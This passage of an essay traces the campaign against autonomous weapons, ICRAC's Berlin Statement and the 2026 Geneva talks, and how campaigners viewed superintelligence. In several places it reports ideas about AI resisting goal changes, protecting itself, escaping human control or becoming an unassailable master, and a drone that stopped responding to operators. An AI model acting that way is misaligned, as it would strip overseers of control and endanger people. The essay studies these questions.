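- limits on the range and weapons of systems with a "man in the loop", and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
- a ban on robot space weapons.

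Only the proposed ban on autonomous systems depends on a machine making the decision. The other four points would apply just as well to a drone whose pilot thought carefully about every shot. For example, the founders wanted to prohibit remote-controlled aircraft carrying nuclear bombs, even though such aircraft make no decisions. They were plainly worried about more than robots that kill without a human decision, and Altmann's work on stability explains the other four points better than Sharkey's work on perception does.

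There is also a practical reason to limit remote-controlled weapons in a treaty about autonomous ones. An armed drone already has an engine, sensors and missiles, so it may need only new software to choose its own targets. If a treaty banned only the software, a state could keep a large fleet of remote-controlled drones and convert them in a crisis.

### The Berlin Statement

ICRAC held its first large meeting in Berlin in autumn 2010, with money from a German foundation and a British trust. The founders date the workshop to September, while the published statement gives October as the date it was endorsed. The participants came from many disciplines and wrote a much more detailed programme than the one from Sheffield.

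ICRAC's Berlin Statement begins by warning that armed robots could speed up warfare, undermine existing arms control agreements and destabilise whole regions. It also warns that very unequal forces encourage kinds of warfare that leave the citizens of the better-armed state less safe. An enemy who cannot reach any soldiers may well target civilians instead. The statement also says that having nobody on board does not give an aircraft the right to violate a country's sovereignty.

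The participants wanted an arms control regime with the following rules.

| Prohibit | Restrict |
|---|---|
| Further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous weapons | The range and payload of armed remote-controlled vehicles |
| Nuclear weapons on new kinds of autonomous or remote-controlled systems | The number of armed remote-controlled systems each state fields, by class and capability |
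| Robotic space weapons | How long these systems can operate |
| | Armed unmanned systems below a minimum size |

All four restrictions apply to weapons under human control. The limit on very small systems reflects a subject that Altmann had studied for years.

The statement also contains the principle of human control that Gubrud later defended. It holds that machines should not decide to kill, injure or incapacitate a person, to start a fight between military units, or to start a war. It allows an exception like Gubrud's for immediate threats, and another for automation that armed forces have long used. It ends by warning about the loss of human control over war.

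The workshop adopted the text by majority vote. According to the published version, participants disagreed about its details and about the underlying ethics, policy and strategy, and some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people signed, including all four founders, and ten of the signatories were based in Germany. Those based elsewhere included Armin Krishnan, who had seen no serious legal barrier to autonomous weapons. His signing was consistent with that view, because the case for arms control does not require the weapons to be illegal already, and the lack of a legal barrier is, if anything, a reason to create one.

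### Human Rights Watch and the Campaign

The four academics were unlikely to persuade many governments with a statement alone. According to Altmann and colleagues, the first outside campaigner to approach the group was Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation. He had taken part in efforts that led to international bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and he discussed autonomous weapons with other organisations. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch asked ICRAC how these weapons related to international humanitarian law.

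In October 2012 Human Rights Watch and ICRAC met Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash in New York. They decided to form a coalition and seek a treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* came out in November, and three days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive that set conditions for developing autonomous weapons instead of forbidding them. The founders thought that governments began to debate the issue in earnest at that point. On 23 April 2013 the coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from the British Parliament.

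The founders do not explain why Human Rights Watch took up the issue when it did, but its earlier work on landmines and cluster munitions is probably part of the reason. Organisations that had helped to win those two bans already had experienced staff and contacts among diplomats, and they could present a robot that might kill the wrong person much as they had presented landmines. It is much harder to build a public campaign around limits on drones' range.

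The campaign soon had its first diplomatic success. Sharkey (2014) reports in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that 87 countries attended a four-day meeting in Geneva in May 2014, the first that states had held on autonomous weapons. He debated Arkin there on whether such weapons could comply with the law, and Asaro spoke on the morality of leaving the decision to kill to humans. No country argued vigorously for the weapons, although Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their advantages. Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban, and none of them was a leading developer of military robots.

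In 2009, ICRAC had asked only that states discuss the matter. Now that they were doing so, it raised its demands. *ICRAC's new mission statement* (Sauer, 2014) calls for a legally binding treaty to prohibit the development, testing, production and use of autonomous weapons "in all circumstances". It still mentions remote-controlled systems, unmanned nuclear weapons and space weapons, but only as subjects for discussion.

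The committee thus became more ambitious about autonomous weapons and put much less emphasis on other weapons. This made tactical sense, since by 2014 many armies had or wanted drones and few would have agreed to give them up. But the committee no longer listed lower thresholds for war or included limits on remote-controlled weapons in its main demand. Its position was now closer to the concerns of Asaro and Human Rights Watch than to Altmann's.

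### Geneva, November 2026

The talks have stayed within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states can add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted them to start negotiating an agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Their Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the last good opportunity to meet that deadline.

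Support for a treaty was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference, and The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) puts the number at nearly 100. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, had voted by 163 to 5 to urge the convention's members to negotiate. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among the nine that abstained. A vote in favour did not necessarily mean support for a binding treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on an instrument without settling its legal form.

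日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the final decision:

| Proposal | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
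| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's text was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meetings is second-hand, but it is the most detailed one. Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening day. By Friday afternoon the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. It then became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions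 and restrictions had been removed.

Russia appears to have done most of the blocking during the talks, and the Associated Press reported that advocacy groups blamed it most. Before the talks, the United States had argued in a working paper that states could put a non-binding document into effect at once and revise it as technology changed, without waiting for ratifications. It also said that nobody had demonstrated a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians.

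The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, from 2023, which only allowed the group of government experts to assemble elements for a possible instrument. The group now has to draft the instrument itself.

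The decision leaves the most important questions to that group of experts, who are to recommend by 2028 whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. They must also decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block the recommendation. The instrument might also add no new prohibitions. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict. It complained that the experts could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict, and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law.

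The conference did endorse the elements the experts had agreed on in September. Under these elements, states should comply with humanitarian law by limiting the kinds of target and the area and duration of an operation, and by making sure that people can stop the weapon where feasible. Some of these measures would also help with Altmann's problem, since a weapon confined to a small area for an hour is less likely to trigger a response from another state's weapons. But the elements do not limit how many such weapons a state may own or where it may station them in peacetime.

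### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban have long objected that nobody can say exactly what it would cover. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on moral machines, signed the Berlin Statement and thought it best never to let an autonomous system decide to use lethal force. But by 2013, as Altmann and colleagues report, they expected a blanket ban to face serious problems over how to define autonomy. They suggested that the US president should instead begin with an executive order limiting what American weapons could do on their own, in the hope that other countries would follow and the limit would become part of humanitarian law.

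The Berlin Statement had already answered that negotiators would work out the definitions, as they do for any treaty. That answer was a little glib, but it has proved partly right. The elements agreed in 2026 describe a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without an operator intervening, and exclude cases where the people planning the attack choose the specific target and the time. The remaining difficulty is that such a definition would probably not cover targeting software like Maven, even if a human approves nearly everything it recommends.

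Verification is a more serious problem. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but two drones may differ only in their software, which an army can change after the inspectors have left. The Berlin Statement calls its principle "verifiable and enforceable" without explaining how anyone would verify it. A treaty could require armed forces to keep sealed records of who ordered each attack, which investigators could examine after a suspected violation. These records might expose a state that had broken the rules in a war, but they would do little beforehand to give its neighbours the reassurance that prevents an arms race.

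Inspectors can check, at least roughly, the Berlin Statement's physical limits on range, payload, number and size. These limits would also reduce the harm that a state could do by secretly switching its drones to autonomous operation. ICRAC gave them less emphasis in 2014, which made its programme simpler to explain but probably harder to verify.

Military powers' main objection is that they would lose weapons that resist jamming and need fewer operators. The Berlin Statement rejects the claim that military necessity will require robots to decide on violence in order to defend themselves and defeat their opponents. It welcomes the prospect that its principle will make robots less effective, particularly against one another. This reply is stronger than it sounds because much of the advantage is relative. If neither side's robots can fire without human approval, neither side is slower. Altmann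 thought that a complete ban on new armed unmanned vehicles might appeal even to the leading military powers if they took a long enough view, since their lead would not last, but he conceded that they were unlikely to agree soon.

But his reply depends on verification. A state that suspects its rival of cheating gives up a real advantage by complying, and it has more to fear the more useful autonomy is. The ban on blinding lasers is therefore a less encouraging precedent than campaigners would like. Armies could easily do without blinding lasers, and these differ from lasers that measure distance in more than their software.

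After the November conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere, and Løvold agreed. States that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Japan's government has argued that countries with advanced technology need to take part in rules on autonomous weapons, and 日本時事新聞 adds that a protocol without them would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

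How much the great powers' absence matters depends on what the treaty is for. A hundred states can do a good deal without them to establish that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong, and companies and allied armies may start to avoid the weapons. But Altmann wanted to prevent an arms race and keep crises slow enough for people to manage, and for that the states most likely to race have to join.

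## What the campaigners said about superintelligence

A campaigner against autonomous weapons could deny that superintelligence will ever exist, leave the possibility open but refuse to argue from it, or say nothing about it. People often blur these three attitudes by saying that the campaigners rejected superintelligence. Only denial contradicts Yudkowsky and the other writers who feared superintelligence. A physicist who never mentions it in a paper on drones may agree with those writers completely.

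The campaigners' own words include all three attitudes. They also include two people, Gubrud and Sparrow, who took the possibility seriously and disliked it.

### Sharkey's dangerous dream

In August 2009, the month before he helped to found ICRAC, Sharkey gave *New Scientist* an interview about why he had stopped believing in AI. The interviewer was Nic Fleming, according to GlobalSpec's *Why AI is a Dangerous Dream* (2009), a notice for engineers. Sharkey called Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions that machines would overtake humans fairy tales. He said they assumed that intelligence is a form of computation, which might be true but might equally be false, and that the mind could be a physical system that no computer can recreate.

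Doubting this assumption is much weaker than claiming that machine intelligence is impossible. But Sharkey went further in the same interview. Futurismic quotes his warning that the myth of AI would speed up progress towards a dystopia in which machines fight wars, police people and care for the vulnerable with "no possibility of empathy, compassion or understanding". If he did not know whether the mind is computational, he could not know that a computer would never understand anything. Perhaps he meant only the machines that armies and care homes were likely to buy in the next few years, which would be enough to support his warning.

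In September, readers discussed the interview on an online forum that Yudkowsky had started earlier that year. The person who posted it strongly disagreed with it but thought it useful to know about a view that might be popular. One commenter had expected something like Yudkowsky's case against building a general AI until somebody could prove it would be friendly, but found an argument that resembled the claims of 1903 that people would never fly. Another suspected Sharkey of dualism, the view that the mind is more than a physical system. One reader defended him on the grounds that philosophers have not agreed on when a physical object counts as carrying out a particular computation, so perhaps nobody could ever be certain that a computer had recreated a mind.

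The disappointed commenter was looking for a reason to be careful with AI, and the interview contained Sharkey's, which was that machines would remain unfeeling. Yudkowsky wanted people to be careful because machines would become powerful, and to a reader who expected that reason, Sharkey's looked like plain scepticism.

Sharkey was blunter in May 2023, when AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* quotes him as saying there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one". He blamed most of the risks on people who believed the hype. He said that systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance were already inaccurate and prejudiced, and that looking for risks that "don't yet exist or might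 never exist" distracted people from these problems.

That last objection is awkward for Sharkey to make, because he had spent sixteen years asking governments to act on weapons that mostly did not yet exist, and his colleague Altmann's whole method was to limit weapons before they arrived. He could fairly point to detailed American plans for the robots, though, and nobody had comparable plans for a superintelligence.

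His doubt about computation still stands in 2026, because nobody has settled whether the mind is a computation. But it matters much less than it did. Machines now do a great deal of intellectual work that was supposed to need a mind, whether or not they understand any of it, so the idea that they might overtake humans no longer looks like a fairy tale. The claim that there is "no evidence" is also harder to defend. No machine had tried to exterminate anyone, but the speed at which machines have gained abilities is evidence too, and there is far more of it than in 2023. None of this affects Sharkey's complaint about prejudiced software.

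### Bishop's three arguments

Mark Bishop came closer to outright denial. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told a television interviewer that AI might redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and supersede humans. Bishop answered in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* that computers would never reproduce all human mental abilities. He gave three arguments, which he develops in his longer chapter on the singularity.

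In his Chinese room argument, the philosopher John Searle imagines himself in a room, following a program's instructions for answering questions in Chinese. He matches symbols he cannot read with other symbols he cannot read, and the people outside receive perfect answers, though he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either, because it would do nothing he had not done.

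Bishop's own argument, Dancing with Pixies, concerns consciousness. Suppose a robot is conscious because of the program it runs. Over a few minutes, with a particular input, the program passes through a series of states q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. A rock also passes through a series of physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ as its atoms move. Anyone can draw up a table that pairs r₁ with q₁, r₂ with q₂, and so on. Under that table, the rock has gone through the same computation as the robot, so the rock should be conscious too, and so should Bishop's cup of tea. If that is absurd, then running a program cannot be what makes something conscious. The argument develops a point that Sharkey's one defender had made on the forum. The usual reply is that the robot, unlike the rock, would have done something else if the input had been different.

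The third argument comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Gödel's incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system F that can express basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could list, has a true statement G that it cannot prove. Penrose holds that a human mathematician can see that G is true. If so, no such system captures everything the mathematician can do, and a computer, which is limited to what its own F can prove, lacks this insight.

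Even if the arguments about understanding and consciousness are sound, they do not limit what a machine can do. Searle's example depends on the answers being perfect. A computer with no more understanding of war than Searle has of Chinese could still plan one brilliantly and defeat its enemies.

Penrose's argument is the only one that implies a failure people could observe, and critics had already found a gap in it. A mathematician can see that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent, and a machine can also prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. Nobody would know whether a system complicated enough to describe a mathematician's brain was consistent. Computers have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This does not settle the dispute about G, but it undermines most of Bishop's broader claim that computers lack creative mathematical insight.

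Bishop concluded that there would always be a "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with an AI would remain more powerful than the AI alone. This is a good prediction because it is testable, but it has failed in chess, where a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best programs. The gap may last longer in work where the hard part is knowing what people want.

He also thought that a robot without understanding could not form its own goals, and so would not try to subjugate anyone unless an engineer had programmed it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom designed his best-known example to answer this objection. In it, a machine built to make paperclips has no ambition, but it uses people as raw material because its makers described its goal badly and never told it not to.

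Bishop still agreed with Hawking that AI might threaten humanity's existence, but he thought it could do so without becoming more intelligent than people. He expected the danger to come from badly designed weapons driving each other into catastrophic escalation. He cited an experiment to show how little the best programs of the day understood. Changes too small for a person to notice made an image-classifying network mislabel a picture, and the same changes also caused errors in a network trained on different pictures.

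Sharkey and Bishop both belonged to ICRAC, and neither believed a superintelligence was coming, but they disagreed about whether AI could end humanity. Bishop thought in 2014 that it could, while Sharkey in 2023 saw no evidence for this.

### Keeping the Terminator out

In a December 2012 *Guardian* article about the Human Rights Watch report, Sharkey assured readers that the robots in question were not cyborgs bent on destroying the human race. There was "not even a whiff of Skynet", according to the extract in Robots and Avatars' *America’s mindless killer robots must be stopped* (2012). Sharkey chose not to frame the issue around superintelligence, a choice that would make sense whatever he believed about the future of AI.

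The campaign had a practical reason to avoid talk of superintelligence. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, quotes the writer Joshua Foust, who argued that public concern about autonomous weapons was partly a product of American science fiction. An official who accepted this explanation could dismiss the concern as a fear taken from films and ignore the legal arguments about distinction and responsibility. Talk of Skynet, a machine that outwits all of humanity, could also have undermined the campaign's argument to diplomats that robots were too limited to recognise a civilian.

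According to Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, most of the science fiction came from journalists and independent bloggers, and much less from the campaign's organisations. But the campaigners contributed to it too. They called the weapons "killer robots" to attract attention to a complicated subject, according to an article in Good Authority. Sharkey had been doing this for years. Times Higher Education remarked in 2009 that a man who wrote articles called "March of the killer robots" and "Robot wars are a reality" was clearly keen to be noticed. The campaign understandably wanted the publicity that the films brought without the ridicule, but it probably could not have had one without the other. Carpenter's *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) includes a photograph of science-fiction imagery at the first Geneva meeting.

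Sharkey also complained to *Times Higher Education* that the military had a strange view of AI based on science fiction. He thought the generals expected too much of robots because they had watched too many films.

Refusing Terminator imagery reveals little about whether a person fears superintelligence, because people who fear it refuse the imagery too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the best known of them, shares Sharkey's dislike of these pictures. He told the journalist Fortson that he gives interviews only if the newspaper agrees not to illustrate them with a Terminator. Russell also campaigned against autonomous weapons and was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made with the Future of Life Institute in which swarms of tiny armed drones hunt down student protesters.

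### Arkin, Asaro and Altmann

In 2013 Arkin, who opposed the campaign, gave a talk called "How to NOT Build a Terminator", which Georgia Tech's *Already Anticipating 'Terminator' Ethics* (2013) mentions. Two years later he spoke in Washington on a panel about whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. He acknowledged to the Georgia Tech Alumni Magazine (2015) that people worried about the potentially profound impact of such computers, but said he was more worried about questions in "the here and now", such as lethal robots and machines that imitate human qualities.

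That is a statement of priorities, which Arkin could hold whether he believed superintelligence was fifty years away or would never come. He had set the subject aside in the same way years earlier, in half a sentence on Moravec and Joy.

Stanford CIS's *How Scared Should I Be of the Singularity?* reproduces part of a *VICE* interview in which Asaro said that computers are "not good at coming up with their own goals". He said it would take a scientific revolution comparable to Einstein's replacement of Newton for them to find and solve problems by themselves. In 2012 he had gone further and written that human judgement exceeds any conceivable computational system.

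At the time of the interview, a program that recognised friends' faces on Facebook could still serve as an unsettling example of AI. AI agents now work through long tasks and decide for themselves which problems to solve along the way, so that part of the prediction has failed. Asaro is still mostly right about the overall goal, which a person usually sets. It is debatable whether the change was a scientific revolution, since much of it came from training larger networks on more data with methods whose basic ideas were already known. The claim about any conceivable system could never be tested, because nobody can examine every system that people might conceive.

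Arkin's remarks date from 2015, and Asaro's interview clearly belongs to the same earlier period, so it would be wrong to count either as an opinion about the AI of the past few years.

Altmann's view on superintelligence is not established. His 2006 book, *Military Nanotechnology*, looks ten to twenty years ahead at extremely small computers, implants in soldiers' bodies and autonomous systems of many sizes. It judges them by whether they would undermine arms control, humanitarian law or stability between states. A weapon could fail all of those tests whether or not it was superintelligent, so applying them gave Altmann no reason to say whether superintelligence was coming. The book's time frame also doesn't show that he ruled out superintelligence in later decades.

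ICRAC's founding statement proposed five subjects for discussion in 2009, and none of them concerns superintelligence either. But the founders wrote it to start talks on arms control, so it would have been odd to include a topic on which they had no agreed view and no treaty to propose.

### Gubrud and the singularity

Mark Gubrud does not fit the usual description of the campaigners. In 1997, while at the University of Maryland, he wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology. The paper contains one of the earliest known uses of the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud used it to mean systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they need not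 be conscious, so Bishop's arguments about consciousness are irrelevant to the danger Gubrud had in mind.

He thought a machine that only equalled human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it would not get tired or distracted, it could be copied without each copy needing twenty years of education, and its circuits would carry signals about a million times faster than nerves. He also discussed the singularity, citing the writer Vernor Vinge, and the argument that machines able to improve themselves would escape human control.

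The paper's main subject was war. Gubrud argued that people had limited the Cold War arms race because they made mistakes, went home to rest and resisted being herded into senseless wars. A fully automated military would have none of these limits. In his extreme case, molecular factories could copy themselves, perhaps every fifteen minutes, doubling their output each time. A country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and face a force 16 times the size of its own, so no government could safely wait to see what the other side intended.

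Gubrud expected AI to create much the same pressure, though more slowly, even without molecular factories, because a fully automated industry can also reproduce itself. A machine intelligence beyond human control frightened him, and he found it "even more frightening" to imagine one committed to warfare and divided against itself, with humanity caught in the crossfire. Molecular factories have not appeared, and AI has developed much faster. By his reasoning this is the worse order, because advanced AI could then speed up the factories' development and military use.

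Thirteen years after that paper, Gubrud presented the first version of the Berlin Statement. In his 2012 personal essay on ICRAC's website, he defended the films that Sharkey disowned. He mentioned Skynet and Colossus, a fictional military supercomputer that seizes control of the world to keep the peace. He wrote that when "serious" people scorned such stories, they showed their own nervousness. He thought artists had turned a real worry into cartoonish plots, and that the plots were worth interpreting.

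In his own interpretation, a military is already a kind of machine with its own agenda, but it is made of people, who can decide that there has been enough killing. Automation gradually removes those people. The AI warlords of the future would not understand what their makers were trying to protect, because their makers would never tell them. A state that wants others to believe its threats will not program its weapons to consider that it might back down or be in the wrong.

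This is quite close to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which also pursues a goal that leaves out what matters. Bostrom's engineers leave it out by mistake, which better engineering might correct. Gubrud's engineers do so because the customer has ordered it for the sake of military discipline, so better engineering would not help.

Gubrud also considered whether an all-wise "super-AI" might impose peace on the world. He asked how anyone would ensure that "an electronic emperor" was benevolent, and in any case saw no reason to think the drift into robotic warfare would lead to peace. His essay proposes a principle that humanity must remain sovereign and a human right not to be ruled by machines that may decide to use force, both of which extend beyond battlefield weapons.

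None of this was ICRAC's official position, but the person who first drafted its central principle had feared both superintelligence and automated war for more than a decade and considered them one problem.

### Sparrow's kind master

In 2007, Sparrow took as a premise the machines that Moravec and Kurzweil predicted, without committing himself to the prediction. He was still undecided in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023), where he notes that there are brilliant people on both sides and admits that he struggles to form an opinion. In a more sceptical footnote, he observes that nobody worries that genetically modified superintelligent tapirs will displace humanity, although they look no more impossible than superintelligent computers. The comparison is weaker now, because AI is progressing rapidly and nobody is making similar progress towards superintelligent tapirs.

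In his main argument, Sparrow assumes the danger is real and considers what would follow. Yudkowsky and others had hoped to make a superintelligence friendly, so that it would look after human interests. Sparrow replies with the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. Under this theory, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests, even if it never interferes. For example, a dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it.

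A government also has power over its citizens, but they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one. Even the friendliest superintelligence would therefore be a master, and people would have good reason to flatter it in case it changed its mind.

Sparrow argues that even if we built a machine that could never want to harm us, we would still depend on its wishes, because it could harm us if it wanted to. He also doubts that something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent, and warns that fixing its idea of our interests would make any error in that idea permanent. The doubt about agency may help his opponents more than him, because a machine that is not an agent cannot be anyone's master. But whoever fixed its desires might well be one, and Sparrow suspects that technology companies and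 their owners find it convenient to discuss whether power is kind instead of who holds it.

He concludes that if AI research really risks producing a superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it at all. The following February, *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (Meckien, 2024) announced a talk in which he was still presenting the argument. He wrote more directly about superintelligence than ICRAC's other founders did, and he did not dismiss the possibility. He objected to building one, even of the kind the Singularity Institute had hoped to build.

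## How independent the two groups were

The two groups count as independent here if neither took its idea from the other, they had no funders in common, and they did not attend the same meetings before each had formed its concern. Each condition has to be judged separately, because people can attend a conference without learning anything from it and can borrow an idea from someone they have never met.

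Yudkowsky published his first long proposal for a friendly AI in 2001, before Sparrow, Asaro or Sharkey had written about armed robots, so he cannot have taken his concern from them. If either group borrowed from the other, it was probably the critics of military robots. But a conference in 2008 was too late to give any of ICRAC's four founders the idea, because Altmann's book came out in 2006 and the other three had all made their worries public by the end of 2007.

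### What the founders had read

In their 2013 account of ICRAC's origins, Altmann and colleagues credit one another's papers and their allies in disarmament and human rights work, and advise readers to be very careful with ideas from science fiction. This is weak evidence of independence, because the account is a short editorial and people don't always remember where they got an idea. The founders' different starting points are stronger evidence. Sharkey began with American military plans, Asaro with just war theory, and Altmann with the verification of disarmament. None of them needed a theory of self-improving machines to go from those concerns to founding ICRAC.

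Sparrow did rely on a prediction from Moravec and Kurzweil for the robot in his 2007 article. But both men looked forward to such machines, so the objection to them was his own.

The two groups might also have drawn on a common source. The most likely one is Bill Joy's 2000 *Wired* article, which Arkin and Veruggio both mention. Joy wrote it after reading Kurzweil and Moravec, and it is about technologies that copy themselves and escape control. It might have made a roboticist uneasy about his work, but it would not have taught him much about who counts as a civilian or who should stand trial.

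Gubrud is the clearest exception, because his 1997 paper cited Vinge, who also inspired Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Gubrud cannot have taken his ideas from the institute, which was founded three years later. But he wrote the first draft of the Berlin Statement, so this shared influence makes ICRAC's 2010 programme less independent than the earlier work of its four founders.

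### Who paid

Altmann and colleagues thank two funders for the 2010 workshop in Berlin: the German Foundation for Peace Research, which the German government set up, and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a British Quaker trust. The Singularity Institute relied on private donors such as the technology investor Peter Thiel. The US Army funded Arkin, who belonged to neither group.

None of these funders overlap, but the acknowledgement covers only one workshop, not all of the founders' research funding. The money arrived in 2010, so it could not have caused worries that its recipients had expressed by 2007. At most, it could have influenced what they wrote in Berlin.

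### Memphis, March 2008

The best-documented early contact took place at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, which the University of Memphis hosted from 1 to 3 March 2008. Arkin presented the second part of his paper on the ethical governor, the part with the formal notation. Ben Goertzel, one of the three editors of the proceedings, was also the Singularity Institute's director of research in those years. In *Announcement*, Goertzel (2007) had advertised the conference on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded.

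Arkin's session had little to do with superintelligence. The programme of the conference, AGI-08, lists him in a session on the architecture of AGI systems, alongside talks on general-purpose reasoning programs, and on the panel that followed. The organisers held a separate workshop on ethics and the future after the main conference. Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" there, arguing that almost any sufficiently advanced machine with a goal will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal. Hugo de Garis spoke about a future war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them. The workshop's list of talks does not include Arkin.

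The conference was also open to people who did not believe in a singularity. In *CFP*, Klein (2007) announced that it would take place in cooperation with AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, and invited papers from every approach, including robotics. Established researchers such as John Laird and Peter Stone contributed. Memphis was also one of many places where Arkin spoke about his work. He presented the other two parts of his paper that winter at conferences on technology in wartime and on human-robot interaction, and later in the year he lectured on the subject in Seoul, Maastricht and several American towns.

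The conference gave people in the two fields a chance to hear each other by early 2008. But it is not evidence that Arkin became concerned there, since he had already spent two years on the Army project and traced his change of mind to Sanremo in 2004. It is also poor evidence about ICRAC, because Arkin opposed the ban that group sought.

Over the next two years, ideas about armed robots reached readers interested in AGI and the singularity. AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* lists a March 2009 talk called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" by the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who had contributed to the Memphis conference. That December, Danaylov (2009) told readers of his singularity blog about Arkin's artificial conscience in *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*. He also described an armed Reaper drone that stopped responding to its operators over Afghanistan, so an American aircraft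 had to shoot it down. A member of an AGI mailing list later reposted Singer's *War Machines*, an article on military robots, and called the subject "the closest to real AGI there is". Readers like these saw armed robots as an early sign of something larger, a claim ICRAC's founders had not made in building their case.

### The AI association's panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, set up a panel to consider the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members. It does not list Arkin, any of ICRAC's founders or anyone from the Singularity Institute. Of the members, only Stone had also contributed to the Memphis conference. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists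 had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of their research.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panel was sceptical overall about a singularity, a large-scale loss of control, and an "intelligence explosion" in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Some members still wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, and the panel favoured work on checking what complex systems might do.

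Another subgroup discussed ethics and law, including subjects familiar to Sharkey and Sparrow. It considered machines that might one day help to target weapons, and who would be liable if an autonomous system caused harm that nobody had foreseen. It also considered machines that appear to care for people without feeling anything, which was Sharkey's complaint about robot nannies. The members may have thought of these subjects independently, or some may have read Sharkey's article in *Science*, published two months before the meeting.

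The panel had no member from either group, and it largely dismissed one group's worry while taking some of the other's seriously. This is good evidence that leading AI researchers of the time saw the two groups' worries as separate subjects, but weaker evidence about whether the groups had influenced each other.

Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist, but that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years. He said the main reason was that machine perception was finally starting to work. That progress also weakened Sharkey's argument.

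A few people already had ties to both groups. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) shared the list of panel members with readers of their blog about machine morality. Their book from the same year discusses Yudkowsky's ideas about friendly AI, and both signed ICRAC's Berlin Statement in 2010.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had spoken at the Memphis workshop, thought the panel had been too reassuring. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) expected machines much more intelligent than humans within the lifetimes of children already born. He accepted that people might well keep control of these machines, but he worried about who those people would be. One of his examples was a dictator with an unassailable robot army. Human Rights Watch raised this danger two years later without appealing to superintelligence.

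### The Future of Life Institute

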